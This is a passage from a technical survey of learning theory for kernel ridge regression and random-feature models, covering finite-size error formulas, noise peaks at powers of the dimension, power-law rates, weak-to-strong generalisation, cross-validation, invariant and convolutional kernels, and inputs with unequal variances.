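up to logarithmic factors, where ℓ is the positive whole number closest to log n/log d. This is d^(−1/2) when n = d^ℓ and d^(−1/4) halfway between two whole powers. The bound also contains an unspecified constant and a high power of a logarithm, so it does not certify the accuracy at any particular moderate size.

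The finite-size formula also removes the need to choose a limit. Misiakiewicz and Saeed give the example of d = 100 and n = 1,000, which could count as n = 10d, n = d^1.5 or n = d²/10. For an interpolating ReLU kernel, the three limits give a noise contribution of 10%, 0% and 17% of τ², respectively. The finite-size formula gives 27%, because at this size the noise that enters through linear functions and the noise that enters through quadratic functions are both substantial. The limit at n = 10d includes only the linear part, and the limit at n = d²/10 includes only the quadratic part.

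Misiakiewicz and Saeed ran simulations on the sphere with d = 24 and no ridge penalty, varying n from 2 to 20,000 and repeating each setting 50 times. The average error followed the formula even at n = 2. The error varied widely between repetitions when n was small, but its standard deviation fell below 15% of the mean once n reached a few dozen.

They also tested the formula on MNIST images of handwritten digits, using three standard kernels without a ridge. They estimated the eigenvalues and the target's coefficients from 25,000 images, and the predicted curves agreed well with the measured errors. No one has verified the theorem's assumptions for such data. The formula cannot hold for every kernel, because for some the test error stays random at every sample size.

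### How the earlier results follow

Suppose the top m eigenvalues are far above ν and the rest far below it. Each of the first m terms in K₁ is then close to 1, and the others add up to T/ν, where T is the sum of the small eigenvalues. The equation becomes n − λ/ν = m + T/ν, or

ν = (λ + T)/(n − m).

When n is much larger than m, this is the penalty (λ + T)/n from the 2021 theorem. K₂/n is then about m/n, which tends to zero, so only the shrinkage error remains. If n is only a few times m, the formula gives a noise contribution of τ² m/(n − m), as in ordinary least squares with m unknowns.

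On the sphere with n of order d, the regression keeps a share p = s(1)/(s(1) + ν) of each linear coefficient. Each of the d linear functions has weight s(1) = μ₁²/d, and all higher-degree functions together have weight μ⋆². Dividing the equation for ν by d then gives the earlier equation for p at infinite width in the proportional regime, and substituting p into the bias and variance gives B_∞ and V_∞.

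### Peaks at whole powers of d

The same calculation works when n is of order d^ℓ for any whole number ℓ. The model has learned all degrees below ℓ, and the degrees above it act as a ridge. For degree ℓ, let

ψ = n/B(ℓ) and ζ = (λ + μ_{>ℓ}²)/μ_ℓ²,

where B(ℓ) ≈ d^ℓ/ℓ! is the number of harmonics and μ_{>ℓ}² is the kernel's total weight above degree ℓ. If p is now the share of a degree-ℓ coefficient that the regression keeps, then ψ = p + ζp/(1 − p), and

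test error = ‖P_ℓ f⋆‖² · ψ(1 − p)²/(ψ − p²) + (‖P_{>ℓ} f⋆‖² + τ²) · p²/(ψ − p²) + ‖P_{>ℓ} f⋆‖².

In *Spectrum of inner-product kernel matrices in the polynomial regime*, Misiakiewicz (2022) obtained this limit from the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix, on both the sphere and the hypercube. Hu and Lu, and Xiao and co-authors, found parallel results in the same year. Misiakiewicz, like Xiao and co-authors, randomises the target's high-degree coefficients in the proof, while Hu and Lu assume that the target depends on a single direction of the input. The later formula by Misiakiewicz and Saeed holds for a fixed target.

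The kernel matrix explains the peak. For n of order d^ℓ, Misiakiewicz shows that it is close to

(low-degree part) + μ_ℓ² Q + μ_{>ℓ}² I.

The low-degree part has few nonzero eigenvalues, all very large. Q comes from the degree-ℓ harmonics. Its eigenvalues follow the Marchenko–Pastur law, as they would if the harmonics were independent random variables, even though the harmonics are all polynomials in the same d coordinates. El Karoui proved the case ℓ = 1 in 2010.

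The nonzero eigenvalues of Q lie between (1 − √ψ)² and (1 + √ψ)². If ψ is well below 1, even the smallest of them is clearly positive, so Q adds to the ridge. If ψ is well above 1, there are several samples for each unknown coefficient. At ψ = 1 there are as many samples as unknown coefficients, and the eigenvalues of Q reach down to zero. In the directions where they are close to zero, only λ + μ_{>ℓ}² limits how strongly the fit amplifies noise. The same happens at every whole power of d, because each degree adds a large group of harmonics with equal eigenvalues.

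Maximising the noise term p²/(ψ − p²) over n gives

peak at n = (1 + ζ)B(ℓ), height ½(√(1 + 1/ζ) − 1).

For small ζ, the peak lies near B(ℓ) and its height is about 1/(2√ζ). The table gives the values for an interpolating ReLU kernel with d = 50.

| Degree ℓ | ζ | n at the peak | Largest noise factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 68 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 1,454 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 495,000 | 0.28 |

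The second peak is the highest because ReLU has a lot of weight at degree 2 and little above it. There is no peak at degree 3, where plain ReLU has no weight.

The noise term can reach a maximum without producing a peak in the test error, because the error on the degree-ℓ part is falling at the same time. For the fourth-degree target without label noise, the test error at n = 1,274 is about 0.45, below the preceding plateau of 0.6. With label noise of variance 0.5, it rises to 0.90, above the plateau. Whether the test error peaks depends on ζ and on the signal-to-noise ratio at degree ℓ, ‖P_ℓ f⋆‖²/(‖P_{>ℓ} f⋆‖² + τ²).

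An explicit ridge penalty λ raises ζ. The best value of ζ is the inverse of the signal-to-noise ratio, by the same argument as for linear regression. In the noisy example this gives λ ≈ 0.13, which lowers the error at n = 1,274 from 0.90 to 0.48.

The simulations with d = 24 show both kinds of curve. Misiakiewicz and Saeed built three kernels whose eigenvalues fall by a factor of 8, 32 or 128 from one degree to the next. With a factor of 8, the higher degrees together have a large weight, ζ is about 6.5 at degree 1, and the largest noise factor there is 0.04. The measured error fell steadily as n grew. With a factor of 128, ζ is about 0.10, the noise factor reaches 1.1, and the measured error rose and fell several times.

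### Finite width at any sample size

For a finite number of neurons, Defilippis and colleagues proved a formula of the same kind in 2024. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, restate it with two effective ridges. Eliminating one of them gives

(n − K₁)(1 − K₁/N) = λ/ν,

with K₁ defined as before. For N = ∞ this is the kernel equation. The test error is

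[Σ_j c_j² (1 + χs_j) (ν/(s_j + ν))² + τ²] / (1 − Υ) − τ²,

where

χ = (K₁ − K₂)/[ν(N − K₂)] and Υ = [K₂ + K₁(K₁ − 2K₂)/N] / [n(1 − K₂/N)].

The term χs_j is the error from approximating ψ_j with N random neurons, and Υ replaces K₂/n. If the eigenfunctions concentrate strongly, the formula's relative error is of order 1/√n + 1/√N, up to factors that depend on the ridge and the spectrum.

If N is much larger than n, the factor 1 − K₁/N is close to 1 and the number of samples limits accuracy. The error is then the same as the kernel's, including its peaks at whole powers of d. If n is much larger than N, K₁ is close to N and the number of neurons limits accuracy. Υ vanishes, χ becomes 1/ν, and the model misses a share ν/(s_j + ν) of the variance of each component. Noise then has no effect, so the error falls smoothly through each whole power of d. On the fourth-degree target, the error is 0.32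 with 1,274 ReLU neurons and unlimited data, and 0.45 with 1,274 samples and unlimited neurons.

When n and N are of the same order, both limits matter. For λ → 0 and N above n, the noise contribution simplifies to

τ² · [K₂/(n − K₂) + n/(N − n)].

The first term is the kernel's, and the second is the increase due to finite width. In the ReLU example with n = 354, the contribution is 39% of τ² for the kernel, 50% with ten neurons per sample, and 94% with 1,000 neurons in total.

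Hu and colleagues had worked out the limits on the sphere for n and N that grow as any powers of d. If both are of order d^ℓ, the error follows Mei and Montanari's formula with d replaced by d^ℓ/ℓ!, μ₁ by μ_ℓ, and μ⋆ by μ_{>ℓ}, applied to the part of the target of degree ℓ and above. (An example in Hu and colleagues' paper divides by ℓ! where their definition requires multiplying.) The variance can then peak both at n = N and near n = d^ℓ/ℓ!.

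If n and N grow as the same non-integer power of d, the error can peak only at n = N, and past that peak it returns to its earlier plateau.

Hu and colleagues also split the error by degree. In the limit, the fitted function matches the target exactly in every degree below the critical degree ℓ and contains nothing above ℓ. The noise in the predictions therefore consists of random degree-ℓ polynomials, which is why a single degree determines the height of each peak.

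### Error rates under power laws

The formulas are also useful when d plays no explicit role and the eigenvalues simply decay as a power law. Assume

s_j = j^(−α) and c_j² = j^(−1−2αr), with α > 1 and r > 0.

A larger r means a smoother target, and r > ½ puts it inside the kernel's function space. Let N = n^g and λ = n^(−h). Defilippis and colleagues derived the error rates from their formula, and Wu and colleagues restate them in terms of

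z = min((1 + h)/α, 1, g).

The effective ridge is of order n^(−αz), so the model learns about the first n^z components. The variance is the number of learned components divided by the number of samples, of order n^(z−1). The bias is of the order of the larger of

n^(−2α·min(r,1)·z) and n^(−g−(2α·min(r,½)−1)z).

The first expression is the error of ridge regression with unlimited neurons. Its exponent stops improving at r = 1 because the ridge penalty shrinks the leading coefficients slightly, and for very smooth targets this shrinkage outweighs the error from the unlearned components. The second expression is the additional error from having only N neurons.

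Balancing bias and variance gives the best rate. With r′ = min(r, 1),

test error ~ n^(−2αr′/(1+2αr′)), at z = 1/(1 + 2αr′),

provided that N is at least of order n^(1 − 2α·min(r,½)/(1+2αr′)). For r up to 1, this is the best rate that any method can guarantee under these conditions.

The table works this out for α = 2 and a million samples, leaving out constant factors.

| Smoothness r | Error rate | Order of the error | Components learned | Ridge λ | Neurons needed |
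|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ | n^(−1/2) | 0.001 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| ½ | n^(−2/3) | 0.0001 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | n^(−4/5) | 0.000016 | 16 | 4,000 | 4,000 |

As the target gets smoother, the model needs to learn fewer components, but the number of neurons it requires first falls and then rises. At r = 1 it needs to learn only 16 components, but it must represent them very accurately to reach the lower error.

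For r = ½, reducing the ridge from 100 to 1 gives z = ½ if there are at least 1,000 neurons. The variance is then of order n^(−1/2), and the error is about ten times the optimum. With only 100 neurons, the smaller ridge does not cause this increase, because z cannot exceed g = 1/3. Using few neurons therefore has the same effect on the rate as using a larger ridge.

These neuron counts can be far below those in Rudi and Rosasco's theorem. For r = ½ and very fast eigenvalue decay, their guarantee requires about n features, whereas the exponent of n here is 1/(1 + α), which tends to zero as α grows. The lower count relies on strong concentration of the eigenfunctions, which many kernels in a fixed low dimension do not have. Rudi and Rosasco's simulations in one dimension matched their higher count.

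### A student that learns from a teacher's labels

In 2023, Burns and co-authors fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from the much weaker GPT-2 and found that the student outperformed its teacher. They called this weak-to-strong generalisation. Wu and colleagues study it in random-feature regression and ask whether the student's error can also fall faster than the teacher's as the amount of data grows.

The teacher is a random-feature model fitted to n noisy labels. The student is another random-feature model, with its own neurons and ridge penalty, fitted to the teacher's predictions on fresh inputs, without any true labels. The eigenvalues and target coefficients follow the power laws above, and z_t and z_s denote the teacher's and the student's values of z.

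A student cannot beat the best possible teacher, because the best exponent is the same for both and a well-tuned teacher already attains it. To improve on its teacher, a student must also learn fewer components (z_s < z_t). If it learns as many or more, it reproduces the teacher's noise at full strength, and its bias is of at least the same order as the teacher's.

The clearest case is a teacher whose ridge is too small. Its predictions contain noise in about n^(z_t) components, with total variance of order n^(z_t−1). A student with a larger ridge keeps only the first n^(z_s) components and removes the noise in the rest, which leaves a variance of order n^(z_s−1). The student also needs at least on the order of n^(z_t) inputs, or its own sampling error becomes too large. When variance dominates the teacher's error, some choice of the student's ridge and size always gives a better exponent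 than the teacher's.

When α = 2 and r = ½, a teacher with no effective regularisation has z_t = 1. Its error does not fall with n, because the noise contribution stays of order τ². A student with n fresh inputs, n^(1/3) neurons and a ridge of n^(1/3) has z_s = 1/3, and its error is of order n^(−2/3), the optimal rate.

The student in this example has far fewer neurons than its teacher, so "weak" and "strong" describe how well each model is regularised rather than how large it is. The student only corrects error that a better ridge would have prevented in the teacher. Wu and colleagues also find settings in which bias dominates the teacher's error and the student still has the better exponent. Ildiz and co-authors had earlier found no improvement in the exponent for linear regression without a ridge, where the student cannot filter out the noise.

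The student's rates are those of its deterministic equivalent. The theorem relating this formula to the student's actual error gives an additive bound instead of a relative one, so it confirms the rates only when the error falls slowly enough. Wu and colleagues conjecture that a relative bound holds more generally. In their experiments on Gaussian inputs and MNIST images, the formula closely matched the student's measured error.

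### Estimating the error from the training data

All these formulas require the eigenvalues and the target's coefficients, which are usually unknown. Generalised cross-validation estimates the error from the training data alone. Craven and Wahba, and Golub, Heath and Wahba, introduced it in the late 1970s as a simpler form of leave-one-out cross-validation, which refits the model without each sample in turn and tests it on that sample.

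Ridge regression needs no refitting. Its fitted values are Sy with S = H(H + λI)⁻¹, and the leave-one-out error on sample i is the ordinary residual divided by 1 − S_ii. Generalised cross-validation replaces each S_ii by the average, tr S/n:

GCV = (training error) / (1 − tr S/n)².

The effective ridge explains why this works. Misiakiewicz and Saeed show that

training error ≈ (λ/(nν))² · R,

where R is again the error on a fresh noisy label. The trace of S is close to K₁ = n − λ/ν, so 1 − tr S/n is close to λ/(nν), and the division recovers R. In the ReLU example with n = 354 and λ = T ≈ 0.091, the ratio λ/(nν) is 0.455. The training error is therefore only 21% of the error on fresh labels, and GCV corrects for this without knowing any eigenvalue.

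At λ = 0 the training error and the divisor are both zero, but cancelling λ² gives an equivalent expression that still makes sense:

GCV = n · yᵀ(H + λI)⁻²y / [tr (H + λI)⁻¹]².

One can thus estimate the test error of an interpolating model from data that it fits perfectly.

Misiakiewicz and Saeed prove that the ratio of GCV to R is close to 1 simultaneously for all λ from 0 to a large maximum, under the same kind of assumptions as their error formula. Choosing the ridge that minimises GCV therefore gives an error only slightly above that of the best ridge, even when the best error is very small. If the kernel's small eigenvalues add too little extra ridge, the guarantee holds only for λ above some positive minimum.

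For random features on the sphere, Hu and colleagues show that GCV, computed with H_N in place of H, converges to R whenever n and N grow as powers of d. Their proof covers each fixed λ > 0 and gives no rate of convergence.

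## How data geometry and symmetry change the cost of learning

The equation for the effective ridge also gives the cost of a single component of the target. Without an explicit ridge, the regression keeps half of the coefficient on ψ_j when ν equals s_j. Substituting ν = s_j into the equation gives the sample size at which this happens:

n = Σ_i s_i/(s_i + s_j).

Each eigenvalue at least as large as s_j adds between a half and one to this sum, and each smaller eigenvalue s_i adds between half and all of s_i/s_j. The sum for component j is therefore roughly the number of eigenfunctions with eigenvalues at least as large as s_j, plus the total of the smaller eigenvalues divided by s_j.

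For a harmonic of degree k on the sphere, both parts of the sample requirement are of order d^k, which gives the isotropic staircase. A kernel that respects a symmetry of the target has fewer eigenfunctions, so it needs fewer samples to learn any function it can learn. If the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, the eigenvalues within one degree spread out, and some polynomials of that degree need far fewer samples than the rest.

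### Functions that shifts leave unchanged

Many targets keep their value when the input changes in a certain way. A handwritten 7 is still a 7 after it moves a few pixels to the left. In *Learning with invariances in random features and kernel models*, Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2021) calculated how much a method gains from building in such a symmetry. Their main example is a one-dimensional image with d pixels and its d cyclic shifts, in which pixels that leave at one end return at the other. The inputs are uniform on the sphere or the hypercube, and the target takes the same value on all shifts of an input.

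Averaging a rotation-invariant kernel h(⟨x, x′⟩/d) over the shifts makes it invariant:

H_inv(x, x′) = (1/d) Σ_g h(⟨x, g·x′⟩/d),

where g·x′ is the shifted input and g runs over all d shifts. In the random-feature version, each neuron averages its output over all shifts of the input. This is a two-layer convolutional network with random filters as wide as the image, followed by global average pooling.

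A shift, like a rotation, preserves the degree of a harmonic. The averaged kernel keeps the eigenvalue s(k) for the harmonics that the shifts leave unchanged and has eigenvalue zero for everything orthogonal to them. The number of useful harmonics of degree k therefore falls from B(k) to a smaller number, D(k).

Mei and colleagues describe the saving with a degeneracy exponent. A group of transformations has exponent a if B(k)/D(k) is of order d^a for every fixed degree k ≥ a. (They write α for this exponent, and their formal definition prints the dimension of a quotient space where it needs the ratio of dimensions.)

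On the hypercube, the eigenfunctions are products of different coordinates, so we can find the exponent for cyclic shifts by counting. With d = 50, the product x₁x₂x₃ has 50 shifted copies, and only their sum is invariant, so 50 eigenfunctions become one. A few products, such as x₁x₂₆, repeat after fewer than 50 shifts.

| Degree k | Products of k coordinates | Invariant sums |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 1 |
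| 2 | 1,225 | 25 |
| 3 | 19,600 | 392 |
| 4 | 230,300 | 4,612 |

In general about d^(k−1)/k! functions remain, so the exponent is 1.

On the sphere, where the harmonics are not single products, Mei and colleagues instead show that D(k)/B(k) is the average, over random inputs x and shifts g, of a fixed polynomial of degree k in the cosine between x and g·x. The polynomial equals 1 when the cosine is 1, so the shift by zero places, which leaves x unchanged, contributes exactly 1/d. The other shifts typically give a cosine of about 1/√d, and for k ≥ 3 their contribution is negligible compared with 1/d. Direct calculations for k = 1 and 2 also give a ratio of order 1/d.

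Cyclic shifts of a two-dimensional image in both directions have exponent 1, while horizontal shifts alone have exponent 1/2 if the image is square. The exponent does not simply measure the number of transformations, however. Mei and colleagues also consider continuous signals made of d Fourier components, which can be shifted by any distance. This group is infinite, but its exponent is also 1. The total frequency of a product of k components can take about kd values, and the product is invariant only if that total is zero. About one product in d is therefore invariant, which gives the exponent of 1.

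Their theorem covers groups with exponent a at most 1. If n lies between d^(ℓ−a) and d^(ℓ+1−a), and N is larger than n by a power of d, the error for an invariant target is ‖P_{>ℓ} f⋆‖². The same holds with n and N exchanged. An ordinary random-feature model needs n and N to be d^a times larger. In the table's example, learning a fourth-degree invariant target takes thousands of samples instead of hundreds of thousands.

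For general groups the proof requires a polynomial activation. For cyclic shifts on the sphere it allows other activations, but they must have at least three derivatives, which excludes ReLU. The simulations suggest that the result holds without this restriction. Mei and colleagues used the tangent kernel of a five-layer ReLU network with d = 30 to fit noiseless invariant targets of degrees 1, 2 and 3. The errors dropped at n of order d, d² and d³ respectively with the ordinary kernel, and at order 1, d and d² with the invariant kernel.

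### Augmented data and averaged predictions

An invariant kernel is one way to use a known symmetry, but practitioners more often rely on data augmentation, which adds transformed copies of the training examples. Li and co-authors showed in 2019 that both methods give the same fitted function in kernel ridge regression.

To see why, suppose the training set contains all d shifts of every input. Shifting a function changes neither its kernel penalty nor its total error on this set, so the unique minimiser must itself be invariant. It makes the same error on all d copies of an example, and among invariant functions the ordinary penalty equals the penalty of H_inv. The two problems are therefore the same, except that the sum of squared errors has d times as many terms on the augmented data, so its ridge must be d times as large to match. (Mei and colleagues state the result with the same λ for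 both, which is exact in the limit of no ridge.)

Augmenting the data with 784 shifts gives the kernel matrix 784 times as many rows, so solving the problem directly takes about 784³ times as many operations.

Another option is to fit an ordinary kernel and then average its predictions over the shifts. This can't increase the error on an invariant target, but it hardly reduces it either. If n lies between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), the ordinary fit is already close to the best polynomial approximation of degree ℓ. For an invariant target, that polynomial is itself invariant, so averaging doesn't change it or add the missing higher-degree terms. With the same data, the invariant kernel also learns the terms of degree ℓ + 1.

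So the symmetry must be imposed before or during the fit. The target must also have this symmetry, because an invariant kernel cannot fit the part of a target that changes under the shifts, no matter how much data is available.

### What convolution and pooling contribute

The filters in this model cover the whole image, whereas convolutional networks usually have small ones. Misiakiewicz and Mei (2021), in *Learning with convolution and pooling operations in kernel methods*, worked out the effect of small filters for a cyclic image of d independent pixels, each +1 or −1. Write x_(k) for the patch of q consecutive pixels that starts at pixel k. The convolutional kernel compares two images patch by patch:

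H(x, x′) = (1/d) Σ_k h(⟨x_(k), x′_(k)⟩/q).

Its eigenfunctions are again products of pixels, but only products that fit inside one patch have nonzero eigenvalues. At degree ℓ there are d·C(q−1, ℓ−1) such products, which is of order dq^(ℓ−1) instead of d^ℓ. With d = 30 and q = 10, this leaves 1,080 of the 4,060 cubic products.

The eigenvalue of a product is proportional to the number of patches that contain it. Two neighbouring pixels share nine patches of length 10, while pixels 1 and 10 share only one, so the regression learns interactions between close pixels first. It never learns interactions between pixels too far apart to share a patch.

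Local average pooling adds up each neuron's outputs over b neighbouring positions. To see its effect, split a local function into parts according to how their coefficients vary along the image. For the part with frequency j, pooling multiplies the eigenvalues by

κ_j = 1 + 2 Σ_k (1 − k/b) cos(2πjk/d), with k from 1 to b − 1.

These factors average 1 over all frequencies, so pooling moves weight between frequencies without adding any. For b = 5 and d = 30, a part of the target with the same coefficient at every position gets a factor of 5, and a part whose coefficients alternate in sign gets 1/5. Pooling therefore makes a target easier to learn if it barely changes under small shifts, and harder if it changes quickly. Pooling over the whole image leaves only the invariant functions.

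Misiakiewicz and Mei compare five kernels on a local, shift-invariant polynomial of degree ℓ. The last column gives the orders for a cubic with d = 30, q = 10 and b = 5.

| Kernel | Samples needed (order) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | d^ℓ | 27,000 |
| Whole-image patches, global pooling | d^(ℓ−1) | 900 |
| Small patches | dq^(ℓ−1) | 3,000 |
| Small patches, local pooling | dq^(ℓ−1)/b | 600 |
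| Small patches, global pooling | q^(ℓ−1) | 100 |

Small patches help most at high degrees, because they replace a factor of d with q for every degree after the first. Pooling saves a single factor of b or d at any degree. The line for local pooling is derived for a slightly simplified kernel whose pooling blocks do not overlap.

Networks often follow pooling with downsampling, which keeps only one of every few outputs. In a one-layer kernel, downsampling seems to make little difference to slowly varying targets. Misiakiewicz and Mei prove that the invariant part is unchanged when the spacing equals the pooling width. They conjecture from numerical checks that slowly varying parts stay nearly the same for any smaller spacing too.

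Their simulation used the sizes in the table and no noise. On the cubic Σ_i x_i x_{i+1} x_{i+2}, the errors of the five kernels dropped in the predicted order, at roughly the predicted sample sizes. When they gave the terms alternating signs, the two kernels without pooling did exactly as well as before, the one with local pooling did worse, and the two with global pooling did no better than a constant prediction.

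The analysis covers only one-layer convolutional kernels, which may already capture much of the benefit. In Bietti's CIFAR-10 experiments, cited by Misiakiewicz and Mei, a one-layer convolutional kernel reached 80.9% accuracy and a three-layer one reached 88.2%. The analysis also assumes that pixels are independent, which is less realistic than the restriction to one layer because neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar.

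### Inputs that vary more in some directions

Because neighbouring pixels are similar, images have large variance in their slowly varying patterns and little in their fine detail. Mei and colleagues tested how this affects the number of samples that symmetry saves. They took the MNIST images, shifted each one at random, and kept only the T strongest of its 784 Fourier components. The invariant kernel needed far fewer samples than the ordinary one to reach the same classification error. The ratio between the two sample sizes grew roughly in proportion to T at first and then levelled off. Components with little variance added little to this ratio, so the dimension that determines the saving is smaller than the number of pixels.

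Ghorbani and colleagues had shown in 2020 that the staircase also describes certain data with unequal variances if an effective dimension replaces d. Wortsman and Loureiro studied a smoother case. The inputs are Gaussian with independent coordinates, and coordinate j has variance

v_j = j^(−α)/r, where r = 1 + 2^(−α) + … + d^(−α).

Dividing by r makes the total variance 1. The kernel is a polynomial in the inner product, H(x, x′) = Σ_m h_m ⟨x, x′⟩^m, with non-negative coefficients h_m.

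Expanding the m-th power gives one term for every product of m coordinates, repetitions allowed. Measuring each coordinate in units of its standard deviation takes a factor √v_j out of each x_j and each x_j′. The eigenvalue for the product of coordinates i₁, …, i_m is then approximately

m! · h_m · v_{i₁} · v_{i₂} ⋯ v_{i_m}.

The formula is approximate because x₁² also has a constant part, which mixes its eigenfunction with those of lower degree. Wortsman and Loureiro prove the formula up to constant factors for any variances. In *Learning between the peaks*, Rizzi, Wortsman Zurich and Loureiro prove that it becomes exact as d grows if Σ_j v_j² tends to zero, a condition that holds for every α up to 1.

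The number r serves as the effective dimension. Since v₁ = 1/r, it is the total variance divided by the largest variance. For large d it is about

d^(1−α)/(1−α) if α < 1, log d if α = 1, and a constant if α > 1.

For α = 2 the constant is 1.64, however many coordinates the input has.

For α below 1, a degree-m polynomial in the first coordinate has an eigenvalue of order r^(−m), so learning it takes about d^(m(1−α)) samples. The last coordinate has variance (1−α)/d, so a degree-m polynomial in it still needs about d^m samples. For large α, the ranges of sample sizes for different degrees overlap, and the spectral gaps close. There is a gap between degrees m and m + 1 only if α is below 1/(m + 1), so at α = 1/2 even the gap between linear and quadratic functions is closed. Error formulas that require a gap then no longer apply.

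### A quadratic target in 10,000 dimensions

Let d = 10,000 and α = 1/2, with the quadratic target (z² − 1)/√2, where z is one coordinate divided by its standard deviation. If z is the first coordinate, learning the target takes on the order of d^(2 × 1/2) = 10⁴ samples. If all coordinates had equal variance, it would take on the order of d² = 10⁸ samples.

The formula for n at the start of this section also gives the constants. For the kernel with h_m = 1/m! up to degree 4, regression without a ridge penalty keeps half of the target's coefficient at the following sample sizes.

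| Target depends on | Order | Samples for half the coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| First coordinate, α = 1/2 | 10⁴ | 35,000 |
| Any coordinate, equal variances | 10⁸ | 46 million |
| Last coordinate, α = 1/2 | 10⁸ | 117 million |

For the first coordinate, the number of samples needed falls by a factor of about 1,300, well short of 10⁴, partly because the effective dimension is 199 rather than √d = 100. Of the 35,000 samples, about 7,500 go to linear functions, whose eigenvalues are all larger than the target's. About 20,000 more go to quadratic functions. Nearly all of these have much smaller eigenvalues, but together they still carry half a unit of weight. Functions of higher degree account for the rest.

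Unequal variances do not help with learning a target in the last coordinate. In this example, such a target needs two and a half times as many samples as it would with equal variances, because that coordinate's variance is only half the average. Wortsman and Loureiro describe equal variances as the worst case, which is true of the exponents but not of the constants.

Their simulation with d = 100 shows the same contrast. The target was a sum of Hermite polynomials of degrees 1 to 3 in a single coordinate. When the target used the first coordinate, the error approached zero for α = 0.9 but stayed on a plateau when the variances were equal. When it used the last coordinate, the error stayed on the same plateau for every α they tried.

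Most directions behave more like the last coordinate than like the first. When α = 1/2, coordinates beyond the first 2,500 contribute half the variance of a random combination of the inputs. With 35,000 samples, the regression recovers less than 1% of a quadratic target in such a direction.

### Learning between the noise peaks

Under rotation symmetry, the regression learns a whole degree at once, and the noise from fitting that degree peaks at about the same sample size. When the variances are unequal, the learning and the noise peak happen at different sample sizes. Rizzi and colleagues prove this for α below 1. They use the error formula of Misiakiewicz and Saeed and verify that its conditions hold for these inputs and kernels.

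They consider targets whose coefficient for the product of coordinates i₁, …, i_m is proportional to (i₁ i₂ ⋯ i_m)^(−ω), with the total variance of each degree fixed. If ω is above 1/2, the squared coefficients have a finite sum even for infinitely many coordinates, so most of the target depends on a few leading ones. The regression then learns the degree-m part when n is of order d^(m(1−α)).

If ω is below 1/2, the target is spread over too many coordinates, and learning its degree-m part still takes order d^m samples. Unequal variances then affect only the share of that part the regression has learned at a given multiple of d^m, and a larger ω increases this share.

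The noise contribution does not depend on the target, and its peaks stay at whole powers of d. Almost all products of m coordinates involve only coordinates far down the list, and their eigenvalues are of order d^(−m) for every α below 1. The regression begins to fit these products when n is of order d^m, even if the target has almost no component along them.

Suppose d = 10,000 and α = 1/4, with an aligned target. The linear part arrives at around 1,000 samples and the quadratic part at around a million. The noise peaks lie near 10⁴ and 10⁸. Increasing the sample from a few million towards 10⁸ thus adds noise without adding any of the quadratic part, until still more data brings the noise down again. (For α = 1/2 the aligned quadratic part arrives at order d, where the regression is also fitting the bulk of the linear functions.)

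The peaks also get lower as α approaches 1. The noise contribution depends on K₂, the sum of the squared shares that the regression keeps. When the eigenvalues of a degree are spread out, an interpolating fit with the same n effective parameters is made up of many small shares, so K₂ is smaller. For the kernel in the worked case, the largest noise contribution near n = d is 28% of the noise variance with equal variances, 24% for α = 1/2 and 9% for α = 0.9.

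Between whole powers of d, the noise still vanishes as d grows, but more slowly as α approaches 1. The valleys in the error curve therefore rise, the peaks fall, and the oscillation gradually disappears.

### When a few directions hold most of the variance

When the input variances fall like j^(−α) with α above 1, the effective dimension stays finite as d grows. Wortsman and Loureiro show that the eigenvalues of a pure power kernel then fall at the same rate, up to logarithmic factors.

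This restores much of the classical behaviour of power-law eigenvalues. Without a ridge, Rizzi and colleagues find the same constant noise contribution, proportional to (α − 1)τ². With a fixed positive ridge, it falls like n^(−1+1/α). The noise contribution of an interpolating fit also tends to zero as α approaches 1 from either side.

Without a ridge, the bias falls like n^(−(2ω−1)) when ω is between 1/2 and α + 1/2, and like n^(−2α) when ω is larger. A fixed ridge divides both exponents by α. For example, with α = 2 and ω = 1, the bias falls like 1/n without a ridge, but the noise contribution does not fall. With a fixed ridge, the bias and the noise contribution both fall like 1/√n, which is the rate that the earlier formulas for power-law eigenvalues give for the best ridge.

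For ω below 1/2, the staircase pattern still holds. Without a ridge, the regression learns the degree-m part only once n exceeds d^m by a factor of some small power of d. A fixed ridge raises the required n to order d^(mα).

Rizzi and colleagues also translate these conditions to targets that depend on one direction. A target that depends on the first coordinate behaves as if ω were very large. A target that depends on a random direction corresponds to ω = α/2 on average, so it counts as unaligned for α below 1 and aligned for α above 1. This translation relies on a conjecture, which their own numerical checks support, that the target's variance is spread over the eigenvalues as if the eigenfunctions were exact Hermite polynomials.

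### How closely images and text fit

The variances are the most realistic part of this model. Rizzi and colleagues point out that images have power-law spectra and that correlations between pairs of tokens in text approximately follow a power law. In photographs, power typically falls roughly as the inverse square of spatial frequency. The number of components up to frequency f grows like f², so this corresponds to α near 1, close to the boundary between the two regimes.

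Images and text are not Gaussian, but this may matter less for kernel regression than one might expect. Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025) propose in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* that the eigenvalues and eigenfunctions of a rotation-invariant kernel depend on the data only through its covariance, to a good approximation. They take the eigenfunctions to be Hermite polynomials, whatever the kernel. Their predictions matched the measured eigenvalues and eigenfunctions for several combinations of kernel and data set, closely enough to predict learning curves. Their proofs cover only Gaussian data in the limit of a wide kernel.

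The labels of real images may not depend mainly on the directions with the most variance. Misiakiewicz and Mei report that whitening the patches, which gives all directions equal variance, greatly improves convolutional kernels on images. If the useful information lay mostly in the high-variance directions, whitening should make learning harder. The improvement suggests that some of it lies in finer detail, which a kernel on the raw pixels needs more data to learn.

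The theorems also leave out many standard kernels. Rizzi and colleagues require the kernel to be a polynomial with non-negative coefficients, so the ReLU kernel fits only after truncation, and they require the target to be a polynomial too. The earlier error theorem of Wortsman and Loureiro covers a kernel they build from Hermite polynomials, and it excludes whole powers of d. The analysis of small patches and pooling assumes independent pixels of equal variance, and Misiakiewicz and Mei leave open how unequal variances affect those kernels.

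## Trained networks compared with their kernel approximation

The error formulas so far describe models in which training adjusts only linear coefficients. They carry over to a trained neural network if its weights stay close enough to their starting values, which depends largely on the scale of the network's output. Write the network as

f(x) = (α/N) Σ_i a_i σ(⟨w_i, x⟩),

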